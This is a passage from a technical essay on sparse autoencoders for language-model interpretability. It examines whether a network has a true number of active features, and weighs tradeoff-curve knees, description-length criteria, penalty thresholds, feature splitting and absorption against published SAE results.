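Gao and colleagues did find that many of their trends between k and reconstruction error on GPT-2 bent at large k, around the point where the SAEs began to learn latents that fire on a large share of tokens. Signs of these latents first appeared at k = 256, and the latents were common at k = 512.

They attribute the bend to the number of dimensions. An SAE with a large k can learn the k directions that account for most of the variance and use them on nearly every token, much like a principal component analysis. This becomes competitive with a sparse solution as k approaches 768, the number of dimensions in GPT-2's activation vectors. A researcher who took the bend for a knee would be at least partly measuring that number. The toy experiment by Song and colleagues, with eight active features in eight dimensions, had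 a similar problem.

An even more direct artefact appears when researchers vary k without retraining. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs at one value of k and then changed the number of active latents at test time. As k increased, the error fell until slightly beyond the training value, then rose substantially. They interpret this as a kind of overfitting to k. A tradeoff curve drawn this way would have a turning point close to the training value.

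Training each SAE on the loss at k plus one-eighth of the loss at 4k removed the turning point. The error then kept falling across the whole range tested, but reconstruction at k itself was slightly worse.

### Reading a knee by eye

Even a smooth curve can appear to have a knee. Suppose the error is k^(−0.5). Quadrupling k always halves the error, so no value of k is special. But on linear axes, the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens, and most people would see a bend.

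A simple rule for locating the bend is to draw a straight line, or chord, between the two ends of the curve and pick the point farthest from it. At that point the curve has the same slope as the chord. If the plot runs from k = 1 to k = N, this means

−0.5 k^(−1.5) = (N^(−0.5) − 1) / (N − 1)

For N = 100 the right-hand side is −0.00909, which gives k = 14. For N = 1,000 it is −0.00097, which gives k = 64. The "knee" moves from 14 to 64 only because the second plot covers a wider range.

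Stretching either axis doesn't move the knee found by the chord rule, but switching to a logarithmic axis does. With log k on the horizontal axis, the knee in the plot up to k = 100 moves from 14 to between 6 and 7. If both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line and has no knee.

The GPT-4 formula behaves the same way. For 131,072 latents, the chord rule puts the knee near k = 163 if the plot runs from k = 32 to 512, and near k = 104 if it stops at 256. Because the knee moves with the plotted range, neither number is evidence about GPT-4.

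Statisticians know this problem from k-means, a method that sorts data points into k clusters. Analysts often plot the error against the number of clusters and look for an elbow. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) shows a clear elbow at 3 for data with three well-separated clusters, but the plot looks much the same for evenly spread data with no clusters. It also warns that the axis scaling and the range of k may change where people see the elbow.

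An analyst can use a statistical test, rather than judging by eye, to compare the elbow with those in reference data that have no clusters. *The elbow statistic* (2026) proposes such a test and reports that it reliably recovers the true number of clusters in synthetic data. But the result still depends on the clustering method and on what the analyst assumes data without clusters look like. With one choice of reference data, k-means typically gave strong evidence for the true number, while with another method, fuzzy c-means, additional clusters tended to be significant.

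A similar test for SAEs would need reference activations without discrete features, and it isn't obvious what those should be. Random Gaussian vectors are one candidate, but a network's activations could differ from them in many ways unrelated to having a definite number of active features. The same problem would arise for knees in other curves, such as the one Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for in decoder similarity, the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions.

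### A long tail of weak features

A smooth curve doesn't show that true features are absent. It can arise if each token has a few strong features and a long tail of weaker ones. As an illustration, suppose that the features are again at right angles and that the i-th largest on a token has magnitude 1/i. The magnitudes are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their squares add up to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645

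The largest feature alone accounts for 61 per cent of this. How many we need in total depends on how much error we accept:

| Squared length explained | Error accepted | Features needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 6 |
| 99% | 1% | 61 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 608 |

Each tenfold reduction in the error requires about ten times as many features. For the same token and the same correct dictionary, the count is 6, 61 or 608 depending only on the error tolerance, and the curve gives no reason to prefer one tolerance over another.

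The token could still have an exact number of active features. If the series stopped after 2,000 terms, the true count would be 2,000 and the error would reach zero at that point. But the error would be only 0.07 per cent at 608 features, so the final drop to zero would be invisible on an ordinary plot. An SAE trained on such data would also have to distinguish very weak features from any noise.

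The slope depends on how quickly the feature magnitudes decay. If the i-th largest magnitude is proportional to i^(−p), with p above one-half, the error after k features falls roughly as k^(1 − 2p). Between k = 32 and k = 512, the error in the GPT-4 formula falls roughly as k^(−0.16), which would correspond to p = 0.58. The hundredth strongest feature on a token would then be about one-fourteenth as strong as the strongest. This is also an illustration, not an estimate for GPT-4, because real features overlap and an SAE learns a different dictionary at each k.

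*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives a related explanation for the smooth dependence on width, based on how often features occur. In its account, an SAE divides a limited number of latents among the features in the data. If feature frequencies follow a power law, the error also falls as a power law as the dictionary grows. Power laws can also arise if some features are manifolds (curved surfaces) that the SAE covers with more and more latents. The paper leaves open which explanation fits real networks, because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or the shapes of the manifolds.

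Smooth scaling is therefore compatible with a definite list of features, with features that have no natural count, and with a mixture of both. This weakens the inference that Cunningham and colleagues drew from the missing knee. It also means the tradeoff curve can't determine a true L0 unless something else sets the tolerance.

One could set the tolerance by measuring how much the error worsens the network's predictions. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. On a common scale where setting the activations to zero scores 0 and leaving them unchanged scores 100 per cent, the SAE scored 98.2 per cent. But the modified model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Whether the error counts as small therefore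 depends on which measure we use.

### What a gap in the magnitudes would change

The count would depend much less on the tolerance if features came in two clearly separated strengths. Suppose a token has 20 features of magnitude 1 and 1,000 of magnitude 0.01. The total squared length is 20.1, of which each strong feature accounts for about 5 per cent and all the weak ones together for 0.5 per cent.

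With this token, we need 20 features whether we accept an error of 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent. In the example with magnitudes 1/i, the same change in tolerance raises the count from 12 to 122. The tradeoff curve would have a knee at 20 that would stay there if we extended the plot. The gap would also give a natural cutoff between "on" and "off", even though the weak features are not exactly zero. The average count over many tokens would be harder to read off a TopK curve, because the gap could be in a different place for each token.

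There is little direct evidence on whether language models have such gaps. Gao and colleagues measured the importance of each latent in their GPT-2 SAEs by its average squared activation. The logarithm of this importance roughly followed a Laplace distribution, which has a single peak, so the latents did not fall into separate strong and weak groups. But averaging over tokens could hide a gap on individual tokens. The researchers also noticed, without measuring it systematically, that a single latent's activations often cluster around several values, especially in early layers. Some latents may therefore have a natural cutoff even if the tradeoff curve has no knee.

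## Choosing the number by shortest description

We can choose the number of active latents in an SAE by minimizing description length, the total bits needed to specify the active latents and the reconstruction error. We can't choose it by minimizing reconstruction error alone, because adding more active latents almost always lowers the error, or by maximizing sparsity alone, because a wide enough dictionary needs only one latent per token. Description length also takes the dictionary's width into account, since specifying which latents are active takes more bits in a wider dictionary. The total may therefore be lowest somewhere between a dense code and an extremely sparse one.

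### Counting bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a general rule for choosing between models of data. Ramirez and Sapiro (2011) explain in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* that the best model under this rule is the one that lets us describe the data completely in the fewest bits, counting the bits for the model's own parameters.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this principle to SAEs. They imagine a sender who wants to transmit a network's activation vectors to a receiver. The sender transmits the decoder once, then a list of active latents for every token, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild approximate copies. The description length (DL) is the total number of bits sent, and its minimum is

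MDL_ε = the smallest DL of any SAE whose loss is below ε

The loss can be the reconstruction error or how much worse the network's predictions get when the copies replace the original vectors. Either way, someone has to choose the tolerance ε first.

With enough tokens, the one-off cost of the decoder becomes negligible, so Ayonrinde and colleagues count only the lists. For each active latent, the sender has to transmit an index, which identifies it among the D latents in the dictionary, and a value. An index takes log₂ D bits. If a value takes B bits, the description length per token is at most about

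L0 × (log₂ D + B)

Suppose one SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, and another has 131,072 latents and reaches the same error with an L0 of 75. With 7 bits per value, the narrow SAE needs 80 × (14 + 7) = 1,680 bits per token and the wide one needs 75 × (17 + 7) = 1,800. The wide SAE is sparser, but its description is longer. Its description would be shorter only if its L0 were below 70.

The penalty for width is mild, however, because doubling the width adds only one bit to each index. Doubling from 131,072 latents increases the description of each active latent from 24 bits to 25, so it shortens the overall description if it cuts L0 by more than 4 per cent.

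The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 implies much larger reductions in description length. Under this formula, reaching an error of 0.336 takes 128 active latents at a width of 131,072 but only about 44 at a width of 1,048,576. The bound falls from 3,072 bits to about 1,190, and each doubling of the width in this range cuts the active count by at least a quarter. If the formula holds at these widths, the shortest description at this tolerance would use an even wider dictionary.

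### The two extremes

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three ways of sending GPT-2's 768-entry activation vectors, with 7 bits per value, to show that ordinary SAEs compress activations.

| Code | Active values per token | Dictionary width | Reported bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense: send the vector itself | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| Existing open-source SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One latent per whole input | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 |

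The last width is the number of possible sequences of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. Indexing one of them takes 1,999 bits. The reported figure is 7 times this, but the bound adds the 7 bits instead, which gives 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest description, but by a smaller margin.

Most of those sequences never occur in any dataset, so a sender could use far fewer latents. If the dictionary had one latent for each token in a billion-token dataset, identifying a latent would take only 30 bits. The total would be 37 bits per token, far below the SAE's 1,405.

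Counting the bits needed to send the decoder rules out this dictionary. Each latent has its own direction of 768 numbers, which the sender uses only once, so the decoder adds 5,376 bits per token. The decoder of the SAE with 25,000 latents would add only about 0.13 bits per token over the same billion tokens. Leaving the decoder out of the count is therefore reasonable for ordinary SAEs, but not for dictionaries that grow with the data.

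The comparison is also uneven because the SAE explains only 93 per cent of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also doesn't single out an L0 of 65, which the SAE's maker had already chosen. With 25,000 latents, any L0 up to 248 would beat the dense code on this bound.

### A tighter count from frequencies

The simple bound treats every latent and every value as equally likely. A good code gives short messages to common events and long ones to rare events, and its average length is close to the entropy of the distribution. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore round the activations to a limited precision, measure how often each latent takes each value, including zero, and add up the entropies:

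DL = Σᵢ Σ_v −pᵢ(v) log₂ pᵢ(v)

where pᵢ(v) is the fraction of tokens on which latent i has the value v. They choose the precision by rounding more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance.

In the GPT-2 example, listing the 65 indices takes 950 bits. If all 25,000 latents fired equally often, each would be active on 0.26 per cent of tokens, and the entropy of its on-or-off state would be 0.026 bits. Encoding these states for the whole dictionary would then take 652 bits. This is shorter because a list of indices also encodes an order, which the receiver doesn't need. Unequal firing rates with the same average would reduce the total further.

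Adding up the latents separately follows from a requirement that Ayonrinde and colleagues call independent additivity. The explanation of several active latents together should roughly equal the sum of their separate explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, so nobody could understand it if the meaning of each latent depended on the others. The requirement rules out decoders that combine latents nonlinearly, even if they compress better.

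The entropy count can also help choose between the two dictionaries for red triangles. Suppose that "red" and "triangle" each occur on 10 per cent of tokens, always at the same strength. One SAE has a latent for each, while the other has three latents, for "red only", "triangle only" and "red triangle", and activates at most one at a time. Both reconstruct every token perfectly.

| Tokens with a red triangle | L0 with two latents | L0 with three | Bits with two latents | Bits with three |
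|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

L0 is always lower with three latents, but description length is shorter only if red triangles make up more than about 2.5 per cent of tokens here. If the two properties were independent, red triangles would make up 1 per cent. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose this kind of comparison as a way to limit undesirable feature splitting, in which an SAE uses several latents for versions of one concept.

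### Strokes in handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with different widths and L0 values that all reached a mean squared error of about 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each nonzero value to roughly 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001. They then plotted description length against L0.

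The curve had a minimum in the middle. The SAEs with a high L0 and a narrow dictionary had latents for small fragments of digits, or for diffuse patterns like those from principal component analysis. Their description length rose in proportion to L0, which suggests that the values took up most of the bits. The SAEs with a low L0 and a wide dictionary had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and specifying which latents were active took many bits. At the minimum, the latents looked like longer line segments or pen strokes that several digits could share.

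This result supports the idea that the shortest description can use parts people find natural. But the SAEs were describing images, not a network's activations, and the researchers judged the latents by eye. Strokes are also an unusually clear case because people write digits with them. The researchers also noticed that description length seemed to start rising at about the width where dead latents became more common, though they didn't test this systematically. Part of the rise may therefore come from the difficulty of training wide SAEs.

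### Earlier attempts at Anthropic

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had already tried a similar measure in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). They suggested defining features as the simplest factorization of a network's activations into a sparse code and a dictionary. They measured simplicity by the total information in the code and dictionary, which they estimated by sorting the entries of each into a 100-bin histogram and adding up how surprising each entry was. Unlike the later GPT-2 comparison, this total included the dictionary.

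Anthropic's researchers tested this approach on synthetic data, which they made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. As they varied the dictionary size and the L1 penalty, the plot of error against total information "bounced" when the size matched the true number of features. Dictionaries of that size gave the best combinations of low error and low information, and they also matched the true directions best. A bounce identifies the number of features in the dictionary, but one would still have to work out how many are active per token. The researchers wrote that finding such bounces in real data would be significant evidence of real features.

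A few months later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried an information measure on SAEs for a one-layer language model. Total information did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse they were. Some SAEs with an L0 in the hundreds and a low error had less total information than sparser SAEs with a higher error. The layer had only 512 activations per token, so an L0 in the hundreds is close to a dense code. The researchers dropped the measure and relied instead on inspecting latents, firing rates, reconstruction error and toy models.

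Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs with different errors, and their total included both the data and the SAE. A lower error could therefore make up for a longer code. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only SAEs with about the same error, but they therefore need to choose ε.

### Two codes with the same L0 and error

Another argument for description length is that L0 and error together may not determine a unique code, even when the dictionary is fixed. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − αf₁, ignoring the rescaling of f₃ to length one. Then

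f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + f₃

Both sides give the same vector with two active latents, so L0 and error are no basis for choosing between them. The Donoho–Elad guarantee doesn't help, because when three directions are dependent it covers only descriptions with one active latent.

Description length can break the tie. Suppose that α = 3, and that f₁ has a value near 1 on half the tokens where it is active and near 4 on one in sixteen. Sending the value near 1 takes 1 bit, and sending the value near 4 takes 4 bits. The code on the left is therefore shorter unless f₃ takes far fewer bits to send than f₂.

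A Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 16 of Gemma 2, may contain a real case. Its latents 2861, 12998 and 16146 approximately fit the pattern as f₁, f₂ and f₃, with α = 0.01. Automatically generated labels relate the first two to symbols and the third to expressing inability. The same activation vector could therefore have two quite different explanations.

This example is weaker than it looks. If the fit is exact, α = 0.01 makes f₂ and f₃ almost the same direction, so the different labels could reflect poor labelling. If the fit is loose, the two codes don't have the same error. The general argument challenges the idea that each vector has one correct explanation, but not the number of active latents, because both codes use two. A network could have a definite L0 even if the argument were right.

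### Choosing L0 at a fixed width

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that MDL can't select an L0 for a given width, because it requires the SAEs being compared to have nearly equal reconstruction error. At a fixed width, changing L0 changes the error.

In the GPT-4 formula, for example, a dictionary with 131,072 latents reaches any given error at only one L0. Once we set an error tolerance, the shortest description is the one that meets it with the fewest active latents. The tolerance therefore determines L0, and description length adds nothing to the choice.

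The objection doesn't apply if the width can vary too. Many pairs of width and L0 then reach the same error, and description length can rank them, as it did for MNIST. The comparison takes a lot of computing, since a researcher has to train many SAEs and adjust each one until its error matches. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work add the entropy directly to the training loss.

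### What the minimum depends on

Even with the tolerance fixed, the best L0 depends on how the sender encodes the latents. In an example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, 10 per cent of tokens involve an animal, and half of these involve a bird. A standard SAE could have separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", which are never active together. This gives an L0 of 0.10 and takes 0.573 bits per token. Another SAE could have one latent for "animal" and another for "bird", with both active when the animal is a bird. This gives an L0 of 0.15.

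If the sender encodes "animal" and "bird" independently, the second SAE's description takes 0.755 bits, which is longer than the first's. But every bird is an animal, so the sender can transmit the state of "bird" only when "animal" is active. This shortens the second SAE's description to 0.569 bits, which is less than the first's. The L0 that gives the shortest description therefore changes from 0.10 to 0.15, although the tokens and their reconstructions are the same.

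If the code were unrestricted, both SAEs would have the same description length. They distinguish the same three cases (no animal, a bird, another animal), so encoding all the latents jointly would take 0.569 bits for either. The description lengths differ only because independent additivity restricts the code. That restriction may be sensible for explanations that people can understand, but this justification concerns human understanding rather than how the network works.

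The best dictionary also depends on the text. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study a simplified case in which concepts have perpendicular directions and are either fully on or off. They keep the idea of a sender and a receiver, but measure the cost of a message by L0 instead of bits. For SAEs whose latents each stand for a single concept, they show that

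L0 + reconstruction error = average number of active concepts

Each active concept either uses one latent or adds one unit of error, so the SAE reaches the true L0 only when the error is zero.

SAEs that mix concepts can do better than this. In an example with three concepts and only two latents, Mencattini and colleagues work out when a latent for a combination gives a lower error than a latent for one of its parts. By their result, a "red triangle" latent in our example gives a lower error than a "triangle" latent whenever more than half of triangles are red, even if the network represents the two concepts separately. Counting bits would change the exact threshold, but the table for red triangles shows the same dependence on frequency.

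The minimum is therefore a definite number only after we choose a tolerance, a way of encoding the latents and a body of text. It could still reflect something about the network if it stayed at about the same L0 when we changed those choices. Ayonrinde and colleagues tested one tolerance, on images, and their GPT-2 comparison includes only one trained SAE, so they give no MDL-optimal L0 for a language model.

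## How dictionary size and penalty change the count

The simplest argument against a true L0 is that the same activation vectors can yield very different values. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, part of Gemma Scope, includes several SAEs with about 262,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They differ in how heavily training penalised active latents, and their average L0s include 11, 21, 36, 121 and 243. A sceptic can conclude that L0 is a property of the method rather than the network.

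The L0 values that developers recommend are rules of thumb. Google labels the available SAE with an L0 closest to 100 "canonical" and expects it to be reasonably useful for most tasks. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests an L0 between 30 and 60 for most people using a later collection, which was trained on newer models.

But a number can depend on a setting and still reflect a property of the thing measured. If a jar contains only sand and marbles, sieves with a wide range of hole sizes will catch exactly the marbles, so the number caught is a fact about the jar. We should therefore ask whether L0 stays the same over a wide range of penalties, and then over a wide range of dictionary sizes.

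### The threshold behind a penalty

Suppose that the features are at right angles to one another and that the SAE already has the correct dictionary. The loss then separates into one term per feature. For a feature of magnitude m and a latent activation a, which can't be negative, an L1 penalty gives

(m − a)² + λa

The slope of this expression with respect to a is −2(m − a) + λ, which is zero at a = m − λ/2. If m is λ/2 or less, this value is zero or negative, so the best choice is a = 0. A latent therefore fires only if its feature's magnitude exceeds λ/2.

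Take a token with six active features, of magnitudes 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1.

| λ | Threshold (λ/2) | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The sceptic is right about this token. The count depends on λ throughout, and it is correct, at six, only if λ is below 0.2.

Suppose a token has magnitudes 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.04. Three latents fire for every λ from 0.1 up to 1.8, an eighteenfold range, because the threshold stays in the gap between 0.05 and 0.9.

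Other penalties have the same plateau. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a loss that adds a fixed λ for each active latent, whatever its activation. Leaving a latent off adds m² to the loss, and switching it on adds λ, so it should fire only if m exceeds √λ. For the token with the gap, this again gives three active latents for any λ from 0.0025 up to 0.81. The coefficients differ between the two penalties, but the count is the same because it depends on the gap.

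Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw something like this plateau in synthetic data with a true L0 of 11. When they trained JumpReLU SAEs, L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. They credit the training method, which they took from Anthropic. The data probably helped too. Each feature was either off or had a magnitude drawn around some average, so few active features were weak enough for the count to depend on the exact threshold.

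TopK and BatchTopK SAEs can't show a plateau, because the trainer sets L0 directly. On the token with the gap, TopK with k = 5 would activate all five latents. To look for a plateau in a language model, a researcher would have to train SAEs at many closely spaced penalty coefficients and plot L0 against the coefficient.

Superposition would make any plateau narrower. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in size. If 200 features of magnitude 1 are active, their overlaps with an absent feature typically add up to about 0.3, positive or negative. An encoder that only compared the activation vector with each direction would need a threshold well above 0.3 to avoid counting absent features. A trained encoder can cancel some of this interference, but a gap between 0.05 and 0.9 would still be less clear than with perpendicular features.

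### When "off" is the unusual state

The count also depends on which state of a feature we treat as zero. An SAE adds a learned offset to every reconstruction. Dorrell shows that when an SAE with a weak L1 penalty describes a single quantity, the best offset is the median of that quantity.

Suppose a feature has magnitude 1 on 60 per cent of tokens and 0 on the rest. It adds 0.6 to the true L0. But its median is 1, so the best SAE includes the feature by default and uses a latent pointing the opposite way to remove it from the other 40 per cent. This latent adds only 0.4 to the SAE's L0, and the reconstruction is just as good.

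This affects only features that are active more than half the time, which should be a small minority if activations are sparse. Dorrell connects the result with other researchers' observation that the densest latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 fire on at least 10 per cent of tokens but never on more than 50 per cent.

### Splitting and combination

Increasing the width changes what each latent stands for. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a wider SAE, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters within base64. This feature splitting doesn't change L0 if each token that activated the original latent now activates exactly one of the three.

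L0 falls when a wider SAE learns latents for combinations such as "red triangle". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A blue square activates two latents in a six-latent SAE, which has one for each colour and one for each shape, but only one in a nine-latent SAE, which has one for each combination.

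An L1 penalty favours the nine latents as well. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each have magnitude 1, two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while a single latent along their sum needs only √2, or about 1.41. According to Dorrell, Till (2024) argued that an SAE with enough latents should therefore encode combinations of features instead of individual features.

The effect grows with the number of properties. Suppose each token has four properties, and each property has ten possible values:

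| What each latent stands for | Width needed | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| One value of one property | 40 | 4 |
| A pair of values | 200 | 2 |
| A full set of four values | 10,000 | 1 |

All three dictionaries can reconstruct every token perfectly.

With an L1 penalty and unlimited width, L0 can fall to 1 or below for any data. Dorrell explains that if two latents with different directions are active on a token, a single latent pointing along their sum can replace them with a lower L1 penalty. Some optimal solution therefore has at most one active latent per token, and none for tokens whose activation vectors lie close enough to the offset. Gao and colleagues made a similar point about reconstruction in infinitely wide SAEs, but here the training objective itself favours the trivial solution.

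Practical SAEs are far from this limit. If a network had 10,000 features, it would have about 50 million pairs of features, and an SAE with 32,768 latents could cover fewer than one in a thousand of them. It would presumably learn only the most useful combinations. How much these combinations lower L0 in a language model depends on how often the same features appear together.

### Absorption

L0 can also be too low in an SAE with the right width. This happens when one feature is active only if another is, as "labrador" implies "dog". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of the word "short", for which a network might activate both a "short" feature and a "starts with S" feature. An SAE can represent both with one active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to its "short" latent and leaving its "starts with S" latent off. The researchers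 call this feature absorption. It is easy to miss because the "starts with S" latent still works on most other words.

They reproduced it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 fired on 25 per cent of inputs and the others on 5 per cent each. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four latents learned all four features correctly. They then changed the data so that feature 1 fired only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 1 now pointed along a mixture of the two features, and the latent for feature 0 stayed off whenever feature 1 was present.

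The average number of active features was 0.25 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.40 in both versions. With absorption, the latent for feature 0 fires on only 20 per cent of inputs, which gives an L0 of 0.35. The missing 0.05 is the rate at which feature 1 occurs. The SAE's width was correct, the features were linear, and the penalty was weak, so none of these explains the undercount.

A Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b, provides a real example. Its latent 6510 activates on tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which activates on forms of the word "short", is active instead. Latent 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction.

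Chanin and colleagues also switched off individual latents to see how the model's ability to name the first letter changed. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. So the model has the information that "short" starts with S, but a count of active latents doesn't include it as a separate item.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and doubt that tuning the width or L0 can remove it. The Gemma Scope SAEs had their cleanest latents for first letters at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. These are well below the L0 of 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate for the same model. But the results varied by letter, and Chanin and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence of an optimal L0.

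Dorrell proves more generally that, under an L1 penalty, an optimal dictionary can't contain two latents if one fires only when the other does, unless they point in the same direction. He checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 SAE and found none that broke his conditions on text like its training data. The absence of hierarchies among latents is therefore not evidence that the network has none. If a network represents "animal", "dog" and "labrador" separately, an L1-trained SAE that reaches its optimum will undercount the active features on tokens about labradors.

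### The same L0 from different latents

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs of different widths on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using the same sparsity penalty coefficient and training text for all of them. The wider SAEs did not have the lower L0 we might expect if wider SAEs combine features.

| Width | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
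| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

L0 stays between 42.4 and 43.9 as the width grows 32-fold, from 3,072 to 98,304 latents. Lieberum and colleagues report a similar result for layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 9B, where SAEs with the same penalty coefficient had an L0 of about 50 at widths from about 16,000 to 524,000.

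The count is stable only while the penalty is fixed, and other penalties give different values, so this is not the plateau we were hoping for. The stability also disappears if we fix the error instead. In the formula for GPT-4, wider dictionaries need far fewer active latents to reach the same error.

The latents that make up the stable number also change. Leask and colleagues showed this by moving latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one, a method they called stitching. They called a latent from the wider SAE novel if its cosine similarity to the closest direction in the narrower SAE was below 0.7, or below 0.4 for the Gemma Scope SAEs. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction latent, because it mostly repeats information that the narrower SAE already has.

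In the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 latents (43 per cent) were novel relative to the SAE with 768. Adding them all to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure", and the narrower SAE has no similar latent. When two SAEs had the same width, 94 per cent of latents had a match above the cutoff, so differences between training runs probably don't explain most of the novelty.

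Adding reconstruction latents to the narrower SAE increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. The researchers therefore replaced groups of latents in the narrower SAE with their reconstruction counterparts from the wider one. By adding novel latents and then making these swaps, they moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Adding novel latents raised L0, while swapping in reconstruction latents lowered it on average, because the wider SAE expresses the same information with fewer active latents.

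Up to at least 12,288 latents, L0 stays nearly constant because two changes largely cancel. As the dictionary grows, the SAE captures more information, but each active latent also carries more of it. There is no obvious reason for these changes to cancel at other penalties or in other models.

### Breaking latents into smaller parts

Leask and colleagues also tested whether the latents of a wide SAE are combinations. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one dictionary, treating each direction as if it were an activation vector. They gave the meta-SAE 2,304 latents and set it to use about four of them for each direction.

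Many of the results were easy to interpret. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent from a set of five. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE trained on the same layer.

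In the table above, the SAEs with 3,072 and 49,152 latents both have an L0 of 42.4. If we replaced each active latent in the wider SAE with four parts, the count would rise to as many as 170 per token. This is a rough upper limit, because several active latents could share a part and common latents may have fewer parts than rare ones. Still, SAEs with the same L0 can be counting units of very different sizes.

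The number four also comes from a setting, so 170 is no better a candidate for the true count than 42.4. The meta-SAE explains only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the remaining variance may be specific to individual latents.

The parts could also make sense because the concepts are related. A network could have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction is close to those for "scientist" and "Germany". Einstein would then be a single active feature, even though its direction is partly a sum of others. We can't tell whether this is the case from the dictionary's geometry without evidence about how later layers use the direction. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units (unique, complete and indivisible ones) exist, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

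### The best L0 for a narrow dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that the right L0 depends on width, but still think each width has one. They tested this on toy data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, using SAEs with only 25 latents. Lower-numbered features fired more often, so they expected a narrow SAE to do best by learning the first 25, of which 7.6 are active at a time on average.

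The SAEs with an L0 near 7.6 had the cleanest latents and the lowest decoder similarity. But their latents still contained traces of the 25 features that had no latent of their own. The researchers conclude that narrower SAEs should generally have a lower L0 than wider ones.

The effect of width on L0 depends on what we hold fixed. As width grows, L0 stays nearly constant in the GPT-2 SAEs if the penalty is fixed, and falls in the GPT-4 formula if the error is fixed. In the toy data, the L0 that gives the cleanest latents rises with width.

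The 7.6 counts how many of the toy data's 25 most common features are active, so it is a fact about the data that depends on the choice of 25. The count for all 50 features is 11, and extending the list wouldn't change it because the data has no other features. For a language model, we could similarly look for a dictionary width beyond which the best L0 stops rising.

The count would stop growing at a practical dictionary width only if features become rare quickly enough. If the i-th most common feature is active on a fraction 1/i of tokens, the 1,024 most common features contribute 7.5 active features per token, the 32,768 most common contribute 11.0, and roughly the million most common contribute 14.4. Each doubling of the width adds about 0.7. If the fraction is 1/i² instead, the total stays below 1.645 at any width, and the 100 most common features already contribute 1.635.

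In the slow case, the network could still have a finite list of features and an exact average count of active ones, but an SAE with fewer latents than there are features would not show that count. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of about 200 active features for Gemma-2-2b comes from SAEs with 32,768 latents, so by their own reasoning it may be too low for the network as a whole.

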